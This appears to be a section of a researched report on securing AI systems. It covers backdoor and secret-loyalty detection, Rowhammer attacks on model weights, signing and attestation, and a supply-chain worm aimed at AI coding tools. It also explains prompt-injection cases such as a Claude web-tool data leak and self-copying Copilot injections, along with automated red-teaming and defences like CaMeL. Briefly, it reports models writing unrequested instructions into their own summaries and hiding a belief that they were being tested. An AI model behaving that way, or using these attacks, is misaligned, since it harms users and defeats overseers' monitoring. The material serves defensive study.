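Even with a high AUROC, a probe can raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose ten requests in a million contain a trigger and the threshold flags 1 per cent of normal requests. The operator would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms to find the ten real cases. It is also uncertain whether the result holds for other model families, or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Lamerton and Roger did not test probes on their loyal models, but they name them as the obvious next thing to try.

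Finding where a model recognises a trigger does not always make it possible to control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German at a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of simpler features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but were not necessary for the switch. Suppressing some other features did stop it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that even single neurons, compared before and after fine-tuning, help an auditor discover planted behaviours.

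#### Turning activity into text

Probes answer only the question they were built for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended tool from Anthropic. One copy of the model under study learns to describe a set of activations h in words, and another learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training reduces the average error

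‖h − rebuilt h‖²

so the description has to carry real information. The tools in the study recovered between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions showed a fixation on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The method also revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate exercise, automated auditors had to find the cause of a fault planted in a model. Auditors that used the method did better than those that didn't, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

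The descriptions are often wrong in detail. A passage about a dynasty might produce a description naming a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They check important findings by other means. This approach is workable for an investigation, where a false lead wastes some time, but much less so for an automatic barrier that must decide whether to stop an agent.

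A complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, and as of December 2026 Lindsey's team at Anthropic concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. According to Lindsey, some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models in use already rely on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also increasingly needed, because inspectors who rely on what a model writes will see less of what it is doing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

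### What each method requires

| Method | Access the inspector needs | What the inspector must already know or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and automated conversations | Ability to send requests | For a narrow loyalty, at least the principal |
| Checks of training data | The data itself | What a harmful example looks like |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | How to measure a suspicious change in the output |
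| Comparison with a matched clean model | Weights, a clean model and varied prompts | Nothing specific, but some prompts must come near the condition |
| Probes | Internal activity during use | What kind of misconduct to look for |
| Translation into text | Internal activity and the means to train two further models | Nothing specific, but findings need checking |

The developer can use every method in the table, but that offers little protection if its own executives planted the behaviour. Someone who downloads a public model usually has the weights but not the training data. They can scan the model and compare it with a clean one, but the comparison works only if the supposedly clean model wasn't derived from the same poisoned model.

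Customers who reach a model only through a company's servers have the fewest ways to inspect it. They can question it, but questioning failed completely against Lamerton and Roger's loyal models until the auditors knew whom to ask about. A government that wants better evidence about such a model must get access to its weights or training data, or appoint an inspector whom the developer will trust with them.

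## Tampering with model weights, and proving that a model is unchanged

Test results apply only to the copy of a model that was tested. Someone with the right access can later replace the model, edit or fine-tune its weights, or corrupt the weights in memory while the model runs. Cryptographic checks on the stored files very reliably detect replacement and editing, if someone runs them. They cannot detect corruption in memory or show that the original model was safe.

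### Replacing or editing a model

An attacker with write access to a model's storage can replace the model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. Banerjee points out that this bypasses every defence on the training data, because the developer's own data may be clean.

An attacker can also edit the existing weights, such as by setting some of them to zero or adding random noise. Banerjee and Aarne give these edits a low priority because they leave obvious traces. Zeroed weights are visible in the file, and noise sharply raises the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Developers normally record the loss whenever they save a copy of the model during training, so they can check for a rise, but Banerjee suspects that some are moving too fast to do so.

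This argument works for crude sabotage but not for careful fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models gave almost the same ordinary replies as the originals, so measuring their loss on ordinary text would probably not have revealed the tampering.

Attackers often get the opportunity to tamper with a model's weights between stages of development. Different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and they keep the model in separate storage between stages, according to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. If the permissions on that storage are too loose, one insider can alter a model that many applications will later use.

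### Corrupting the weights in memory

A running model's weights sit in a graphics processor's memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The cells holding these charges are arranged in rows, and repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from the rows beside it, flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

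*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and also available from cloud companies. The researchers attacked five well-known image classifiers that had labelled between 57 and 80 per cent of test pictures correctly. Flipping a single bit in each model cut its accuracy to about 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

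One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. These models used 16 bits per weight, in a format where the value is

± (1 + f) × 2^(e − 15)

with five of the bits holding the exponent e and ten holding the fraction f. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, so the weight becomes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times larger. A weight of 0.02 turns into about 1,311 and swamps everything around it. Two of the four flips that Lin and colleagues tried hit this bit. The other two changed only the fraction and had almost no effect.

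The figure of 0.1 per cent is the worst result of 50 attempts on each model, though with one of the damaging flips it took eight attempts on average to destroy nearly all of the accuracy. The attacker also had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. The attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips hit the exponent bit that matters in that format.

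A classifier that gets everything wrong is easy to notice, but subtler changes require control over which bits flip. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers planted backdoors by flipping specific bits.

#### Successors in 2026

The same laboratory, at the University of Toronto, published two stronger attacks in 2026. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gained access to all the memory of an A6000, and from there to the whole computer. It reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to 0 by altering one instruction in a mathematics library that the models used. The weights were unchanged, so even a check of the copy in memory would have found nothing wrong with them.

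Both attacks were designed for cards with error correction turned off. When it is on, the card stores extra bits with each small block of data so that it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. In the first study, error correction used about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud companies that left error correction off by default.

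NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main remedy, and it stopped these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with error correction off. The 2025 attack had produced 16. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, and three can make the card "repair" the data to a wrong value without warning.

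With error correction on, the researchers' A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each made the card unusable until someone reset it. They also took full control of the host computer despite error correction. An attacker with that control can replace a model using ordinary commands, so they no longer need to flip its bits.

Error correction is still useful because it blocks the weaker attacks. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger correcting codes, and memory that counts how often a program reads each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Administrators can also watch the card's error counts, although the counter for repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. NVIDIA has updated its guidance, according to OSG (2026), which issues security notices to research computing centres. The simplest precaution is not to share a vulnerable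 card with strangers.

The danger seems smaller for the largest models, which mostly run on data-centre processors with a different type of memory. The 2025 attack caused no bit flips on the A100, which has this type of memory, and GPUThor caused none on the other processors with it, or on the newer cards, that the researchers tested. Other attacks might still succeed, since the A6000 with error correction on also looked safe until August 2026.

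### How a signature detects a changed bit

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Computers store the letters *b* and *c* as codes that differ in a single bit, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is excellent evidence that two files are identical.

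A hash on its own doesn't protect someone who downloads a model. If attackers can replace the model on a website, they can probably also replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model file M.

1. The developer computes its hash, h = H(M).
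2. The developer's software combines h with the private key to make a signature s, and the developer publishes M and s together.
3. On the way to the user, one bit of one weight changes, which gives a slightly different file M′.
4. The user's software computes H(M′), which looks nothing like h.
5. The software checks s against H(M′) with the public key. The signature belongs to a different hash, so the check fails and the software refuses to load the file.

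An attacker who alters the weights cannot produce a valid signature for them without the private key. The same check catches both a complete replacement and a careful fine-tune, because changing even one bit invalidates the signature, however well the new model behaves on tests.

The protection depends on the user having the right public key, the developer keeping the private key secret, and someone doing the check at the right time. A check at download does not detect later changes to the file. Banerjee recommends regularly comparing a deployed model with a reference hash, which takes little time. A computer that reads 2 gigabytes a second would need a little over eight minutes to check a one-terabyte model.

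Such a check reads the stored file, so it would miss the Rowhammer attacks, which changed the copy in memory and left the file intact. An operator could periodically reload the weights from the checked file, which would remove the corruption but not reveal it.

### Records of what a model is made of

A published model is a folder containing settings, a chat template, and weights that are often split over many files. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, published by the Open Source Security Foundation in June 2025, covers the whole folder. The signing tool hashes every file, lists the file names and hashes, and signs the list. Checking the signature therefore reveals changes to the template as well as the weights. Developers can sign with their own key, a company certificate, or Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an account and records it in a public log. NVIDIA has signed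 the models in its catalogue in this way since March 2025.

Build provenance is a record of how a file was built. Under the main standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), this record is a signed statement of which build service produced a package, from which source code and with which settings. At level 2, a hosted service makes and signs the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds, so that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing key. npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, offers level 2, according to SLSA (2026).

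The record helps only users who know what it should contain. According to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, SLSA's build levels protect against tampering "when the consumer verifies artifacts against expectations". A tool that only checks that a valid record exists will accept a package from an unexpected place.

An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, earlier models and software libraries that went into a model. SPDX and CycloneDX, two general formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. The dataset entries repeat much of what a data provenance record contains. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants a protected record of the training data mixture, such as 80 per cent from high-quality sources, 15 per cent from news and 5 per cent from forums. Editing a few numbers in a settings file changes that mixture and could alter a model considerably.

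Like a provenance record, the list helps a company trace affected models after an incident. But the list's author can leave things out, and a signature proves only who wrote the list.

### The Miasma worm

Ordinary software packages have carried provenance records for longer than models have, and they show how such records fail. On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat on npm. Microsoft (2026) analysed the malware, counted more than 90 versions, and confirmed that the packages "carried authentic provenance signatures".

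Wiz's *Miasma* (2026), a separate analysis of the packages, also reports valid SLSA records. Wiz traced the attack to a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, which the attacker used to add changes that bypassed code review, including a small release script that requested permission to publish. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the compromised account and the unauthorised changes but does not mention provenance. The claim that the records were valid therefore comes from two companies that examined the attack first-hand.

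The SANS Internet Storm Center explains that the records were valid because they were accurate: Red Hat's own release process had built the packages, and it had run the attacker's steps along with the normal ones.

Together, the packages had about 80,000 downloads a week. The malware stole passwords and keys from each infected computer, then used them to publish infected versions of the victim's other packages. Microsoft calls the provenance on those later packages "forged" because the malware produced it under stolen identities. Red Hat found no sign that the malicious code had reached its products.

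The worm then moved to source code. On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The attacker had added files that started the malware as soon as a programmer opened the repository in certain tools, including the AI coding assistants Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

#### Whether stricter provenance would have helped

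A closely related attack had struck TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript packages, on 11 May. It spread to more than 170 packages, some of them from the AI company Mistral. Several reports said the malicious packages had valid level 3 records, but the SLSA project disagreed. It said the signatures were valid but the build service did not meet the level 3 requirements, because the attacker had planted files in a store that builds shared and had then taken the publishing credential from a running build. Proper isolation would have prevented this.

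Isolation would probably not have stopped Miasma, because the attacker could start a build with the stolen account and did not need to break into another one. A check on the source might have worked better. Wiz reports that the changes arrived on newly created side branches, so a user who accepted only packages built from the main branch could have rejected the resulting packages. SLSA now has a source track, which records whether a change went through review. Neither check would have caught the TanStack packages by itself, since their records listed the correct project, script and branch.

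The SLSA project also recommends independent rebuilding, in which another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own computers and compares the results. Wiz found that the malicious Red Hat packages did not match their published source, so a rebuild from that source would have produced different packages. The equivalent for a model is to repeat the training, which costs far more and rarely gives an identical result.

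### Whether a signed model is a trustworthy model

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since, so a model poisoned before signing passes the check. A model also passes if a company's executives gave it a secret loyalty before signing, because they control the signing key.

Companies that advertise signed models as trusted models therefore claim too much. But signatures help people link other evidence to a particular model file. Suppose an independent laboratory examines a model and publishes its findings with the model's hash. Anyone who later runs a file with that hash knows that the findings apply to it. Without the hash, they couldn't tell whether the developer or an intruder had replaced the model after the examination.

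A signature also helps investigators trace the cause when a model misbehaves. If the signature is valid, the problem arose before signing, with the developer or its suppliers, or it lies in the software around the model. If the signature fails, someone changed the file after it was signed.

### Hardware attestation and confidential computing

A signature check is a program, so whoever controls the computer can switch it off or make it report success. A customer who sends confidential documents to a model in a remote data centre cannot tell which model is answering. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a chip produce signed evidence of the software a machine has started.

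The chip hashes each piece of software before the machine runs it. It combines every new hash with the value r that it already holds:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component))

The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, software that loads later cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. To request evidence, the customer's computer sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with r. The random number prevents a dishonest operator from replaying an old answer. The chip signs with a key that never leaves it, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

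Someone then has to compare r with the expected value. The customer can do this, but often a service run by the chip's maker or the cloud company does it, and the customer has to trust that service. A developer can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that pass the check.

The measurement normally covers the software that starts the machine. It includes the weights only if that software is programmed to hash them during loading. The measurement is taken at load time, so it would not reveal a bit that flipped later.

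Confidential computing also encrypts memory, so the machine's operator cannot read or predictably alter what a program is doing. NVIDIA has offered it for data-centre processors since the H100. This mode gives one customer the whole processor, which also prevents the kind of tampering between customers that Lin and colleagues demonstrated in 2025.

#### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published *TEE.fail*, an attack on these protections by someone who can open the machine. Using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars, they recorded the traffic between a processor and its memory. Because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, they could use the patterns to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can produce valid evidence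 for software that is not running. They also showed how to run AI programs without protection while NVIDIA's attestation indicated that they were protected. In the same month, another group published *Battering RAM*, which used a device costing about 50 dollars to defeat memory encryption on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD say their designs do not cover this kind of attack. Many customers can accept that, because an intruder on the network cannot attach a device to a circuit board, and a cloud company can guard its buildings.

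The exclusion matters much more when the owner of the machines is the suspect. A government might want proof that a company is running the model its inspectors approved. The company has its own technicians, unlimited time and physical access to every server, so attestation from the company's own chips is weak evidence unless inspectors also control access to the hardware. Anyone who extracts one key can also use it to pass off many other machines as genuine until the manufacturer revokes it.

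### Checking integrity during training

The hash of a finished model is fixed, so defenders can detect a change to the weights by comparing hashes. During training, the program changes all the weights at every step, so there is no correct hash in advance to compare with, and an unauthorised change looks like any other update.

Developers do save checkpoints, and they can sign each one and verify it before the next stage begins, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. They can also link the records. If w is the checkpoint at the end of segment k of the training, the record for that segment could be

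L_k = H(L_(k−1) ‖ H(w_k) ‖ H(data_k) ‖ H(code_k))

Nobody can then alter an old checkpoint, or the list of data used, without changing every later record. The developer has to keep a copy of the latest record somewhere an intruder cannot reach. Such a chain would catch a model swap between two segments, but not a change made while a segment was running, because the developer would hash and record the altered result.

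The checkpoints also take up space. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill 2 terabytes, and the extra numbers needed to resume training make each checkpoint several times larger. A thousand checkpoints would need at least 2 petabytes.

#### Repeating part of the run

To find a change within a segment of training, an auditor can start from the checkpoint before that segment, repeat the training with the recorded data and code, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed similar checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

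Repeating everything would double the cost of training, so the auditor would choose segments at random. If each segment has a chance f of selection and an attacker has tampered with m of them, the chance of repeating at least one of those is

1 − (1 − f)^m

The added computing is roughly the share f of the original run.

| Share of the training repeated | 1 segment altered | 10 altered | 100 altered |
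|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Spot checks are therefore likely to catch prolonged interference but to miss a single brief change. Developers could repeat only a sample of pretraining but all of post-training, which is much shorter.

The comparison is also difficult because two honest runs seldom match exactly. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In the 16-bit format described above, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. Training then carries each tiny difference into the next step.

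An auditor who repeats a training run can allow for small differences by accepting any result within some distance of the recorded weights, but an attacker might hide a small change inside that allowance. The auditor could instead require training to be exactly repeatable, which means fixing the order of every operation. PyTorch has settings for this, but its documentation warns that they often make programs slower and that results may still differ between versions and types of hardware. The auditor would therefore need the same processors and software as the original run. Even a 5 per cent slowdown could add millions of dollars to a training run that costs hundreds of millions.

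Repeating a training run exactly also reproduces any poison in the data. A match confirms that the recorded data and code produced these weights, but someone still has to judge whether the data and code were acceptable.

#### Approval by several people

Developers can also require a second person to approve each change to the training code, data or settings, so that one dishonest employee or stolen account is not enough to tamper with the model. The main drawback is the time this takes. If a team makes 200 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take more than 33 hours, the full working day of about four people. Reviewers with that much work tend to approve changes without reading them closely.

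The approval rule also has to apply to the people who administer it. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruder used the owner's credential to turn off the approval requirement, and at Red Hat one employee's account could start a release without review. A stronger arrangement would require several people to agree before anyone, including the owner, can change the rule. It would also include a slower emergency procedure that alerts everyone when someone uses it.

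## Instructions hidden in what an AI system reads

An attacker can change what an AI system does without altering its weights, training data or software. Language models act on text, and agents read a lot of text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in a system's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions from its user or operator. The programmer Simon Willison introduced the term in 2022.

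OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the operator's or developer's instructions, as when a customer talks a shop's assistant into ignoring its refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in something the agent reads for the user, such as a web page, an email or a tool's reply. For example, a stranger might send an email with hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant to forward private messages. The indirect form is the bigger danger for people who use agents, because they are the victims and may never see the text that caused the harm.

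### One stream of text

Let s be the operator's instructions, u the user's request and d a document the agent has opened. The serving software joins them end to end, and the model calculates the probability of each possible output y from the whole sequence:

p(y | s ‖ u ‖ d)

Markers show where each part begins, but the model reads them as part of the same sequence and has learned only from examples how much they matter. Nothing in the calculation stops words in d from affecting y the way words in u do. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the common diagnosis that language models lack any mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data.

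When a model works out who wrote a passage, the style of the text can count for more than the markers around it, according to Willison's summary of a study by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell. A passage written in the style of the model's own reasoning may therefore influence the model as much as that reasoning does, wherever the passage came from.

Programmers met a similar problem in the databases behind websites. A site might build a database command by pasting in a name that a visitor has typed. If the visitor types a fragment of a command instead, the database may run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language used to write such commands. The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name only after the database has worked out the command's structure, so the database treats whatever the visitor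 typed as a name.

A language model has no such empty place, because it handles every word with the same calculation. Even a perfect marker would solve only part of the problem, since users often want a document to influence what the agent does. Someone who asks an assistant to pay an invoice wants it to use the invoice's amount and account number. An email that says "please reply by Friday" is both information and a request, and whether the assistant should act on it depends on what the user wants, whereas a database can always treat a name as data.

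### A leak through Claude's web tool

In July 2026 Willison described a flaw that Ayush Paul had found in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Claude can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations, and it has a tool for opening web pages. An attacker could write a page instructing Claude to put those facts into a web address and open that address, which would send them to the attacker. Anthropic had anticipated this and restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. The software enforced this restriction, so text on a page could not override it.

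The flaw came from an exception to this rule that let Claude also open links it found on pages it had already opened. An attacker's page could offer a set of links, and the ones Claude opened could reveal information available to it. In Paul's demonstration, Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it opens. The fix made the tool less useful, but it works even if a page deceives the model completely.

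### How a passing manipulation becomes lasting

An injection in a single web page normally loses its effect when the conversation ends. It can last much longer if the agent, or the attacker, saves the text somewhere the agent will read again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an agent's choice of action a as

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h)

where θ stands for the weights, x for the current request, e for retrieved documents and tool descriptions, m for memory and configuration, and h for the surrounding software with its permissions. A change to e, m or h can alter the agent's behaviour while θ stays exactly the same. The signature on the model would still be valid, and a scan of the weights would find nothing.

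| Where the text is stored | When the model reads it again | What the owner has to clean |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | In later conversations, when the software judges the entry relevant | The entry and any notes the agent based on it |
| A configuration or start-up file | At the start of every session | The file, from a trusted copy |
| The description of a tool | Whenever the agent is told which tools it has | The tool, or the supplier's altered description |
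| A store of documents | When a question resembles the planted document | The document and every copy of it |

A tool description is a short text that explains to the model what a tool does and when to use it. The model reads the description before using the tool, so a malicious one can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. The supplier may also be able to change the description after the user has approved the tool.

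A document store converts each document and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then adds the documents that most closely match the question to the model's input. A planted document therefore has no effect until someone asks about its subject. To the user, this looks much like a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a question, although anyone who opens the document can read the attacker's text.

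Hidden instructions can also spread from one document to another. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy found a way to make them copy themselves through Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. When someone used an infected document as source material, Copilot could follow the instructions and also copy them into the new document, which could then infect others. Deleting the original document would not have stopped the spread. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but at the end of July 2026 there was still no remedy for the whole class of attack.

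Agents also write notes for themselves. When a long task fills a model's input space, the software asks the model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI found that some models in training had added instructions to these summaries that nobody had given them. In the case Willison quotes, the model added that it did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no change in how the model worked afterwards, and said the behaviour was extremely rare and had not occurred in the training run that produced the final GPT-6 Astra. However, when an agent relies on its own summaries, anything that influenced them can affect its later work, including any web page it read.

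*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found experiments in which researchers planted lasting instructions in memory, document stores and agent software, often with high success rates. As of 5 August 2026, it had found no public case of an attack that combined a dormant instruction, a later trigger and coordinated destruction across many agents.

To keep out such instructions, the software can record the source of every memory entry and require approval before an agent changes its own configuration. An entry from a stranger's email would then still be labelled as such in later conversations, instead of appearing to be the agent's own conclusion.

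### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. The usual ranking puts the developer's and operator's instructions first, then the user's, then text from tools. If a web page contains an instruction to do something the user did not ask for, the model should ignore that instruction and carry on with the task.

The first published version of this training appeared in 2024. Its developers taught GPT-3.5 three levels of instruction priority using artificial conflicts between instructions, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. That paper's own method uses five levels and treats a violation as more serious when it breaks a higher-level instruction. It borrows a computer security rule called "no write up", which forbids a less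 trusted source from changing what a more trusted one has settled.

Training can improve how well a model ranks conflicting instructions by their source. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on a set of these conflicts and compared it with the original. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user instructions, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user instructions. It stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer instructions. The trained model did no worse on a test of scientific knowledge, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

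A few fixed priority levels may be too coarse for an agent that reads text from an employer, several colleagues, other agents and the open web. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving every passage a number. When two passages conflict, the model follows the one with the lower number. If the numbers are equal, it follows the later passage. This allows finer distinctions, even within a single message, but the surrounding software must assign the numbers correctly.

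Training a model to rank its sources makes wrong labels more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that such a model gives more influence to any text labelled as privileged, so an attacker who gets that label onto their own text, for example through a malicious chat template, benefits from the training. Ordinary training data strengthens the effect, because its conversations nearly always show a model obeying its system prompt.

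#### Training against an automated attacker

The ranking has to hold against people trying to break it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) described a model trained solely to attack other models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a real failure, such as a successful injection. The defending models earned a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could have scored well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack.

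OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the scenarios that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had used in a large public competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of them, while human competitors had succeeded in 13 per cent. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of direct attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability.

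Ranking helps least when a malicious instruction doesn't conflict with any other instruction. Willison gives the example of a software package whose documentation includes an instruction to install a second package before running its tests. Legitimate documentation often contains the same kind of instruction. If the second package is malicious, an agent that installs it is still doing what its user asked, and the ranking gives it no reason to stop.

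### Separating the plan from untrusted text

The other approach is to assume that untrusted text will sometimes mislead the model, and to design the system so that this text still cannot determine the agent's actions. Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which develops this idea.

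Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the project report to the person named in Leo's latest email. CaMeL's planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program, here in plain words:

1. Fetch Leo's latest email.
2. Have the reading model find the recipient's address in the email.
3. Fetch the project report.
4. Send the report to that address.

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the steps. The planning model never receives the email. The reading model processes it but can only return a value, in this case an address.

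Suppose Leo has pasted text from a website into the email without noticing that it contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files. The instruction can't make the agent delete them, because the plan has no step for deleting files and the reading model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on using this design with several cooperating agents, describes it as separating the agent's control flow (the choice and order of its actions) from the processing of untrusted data.

 

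The hidden text could still make the reading model return a stranger's address. The plan would then be the right one, but the report would go to the wrong person. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL deals with this. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Leo's email | Leo | The user and Leo |
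| The address | Leo's email, through the reading model | The user and Leo |
| The project report | The user's files | The user, Leo and Mina |

Before each tool use, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that checks the labels and allows or denies the action. A sensible policy for email requires every recipient to already have the right to read what the agent is sending. The interpreter sends the report if the email names Mina, but blocks it if the hidden text has substituted a stranger's address, however convincing that text was.

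The protection has limits. If the hidden text replaced Mina's address with Leo's, the policy would let the report go to Leo, because both are allowed to read it. If the user had only asked for a summary of the email, the summary could be false. The policy would also block a legitimate request to send the report to somebody new, unless the user approved the exception. Because CaMeL checks policies while a task runs, it may stop the task halfway through, which is one reason *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the plan before it runs.

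#### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with injected instructions in the material the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the defence CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's attacks. CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* lists: limiting the agent to tools that seem relevant, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

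Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Some of this gap results from CaMeL's design. Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a colleague's email, such as a to-do list. CaMeL has to write its plan before the email is read, so it cannot turn the list into actions. It also performs poorly when the planning model can't predict what form the data will take.

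A loss of seven percentage points is modest on this benchmark, but the loss could be larger for an agent investigating a software fault, where each step depends on what the last one found. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

### Least privilege for agents

Most agents don't have an interpreter like CaMeL's, but their owners can still limit what the agents can do. The principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email has to read messages but doesn't have to send or delete them. If it only has permission to read, a hidden instruction could still corrupt the summary but couldn't make the assistant send or delete messages.

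Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data by injection, so removing any one prevents the theft. For example, an agent that handles confidential files could work without internet access, while a separate agent without access to the files searches the web. Injected instructions could still cause other damage, such as deleting the files.

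Asking the user to approve every action is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimated that auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow each action, would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. People who must approve actions every few steps stop reading the requests, so it is safer to withhold a permission from the agent entirely than to have it ask the user each time.

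### Success rates in 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now often include prompt injection tests. The table combines figures from GPT-6 Astra's system card with figures for Anthropic's models from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from VentureBeat. In all but the last two rows, an attack counts as successful if at least one of the permitted attempts worked.

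| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5% |
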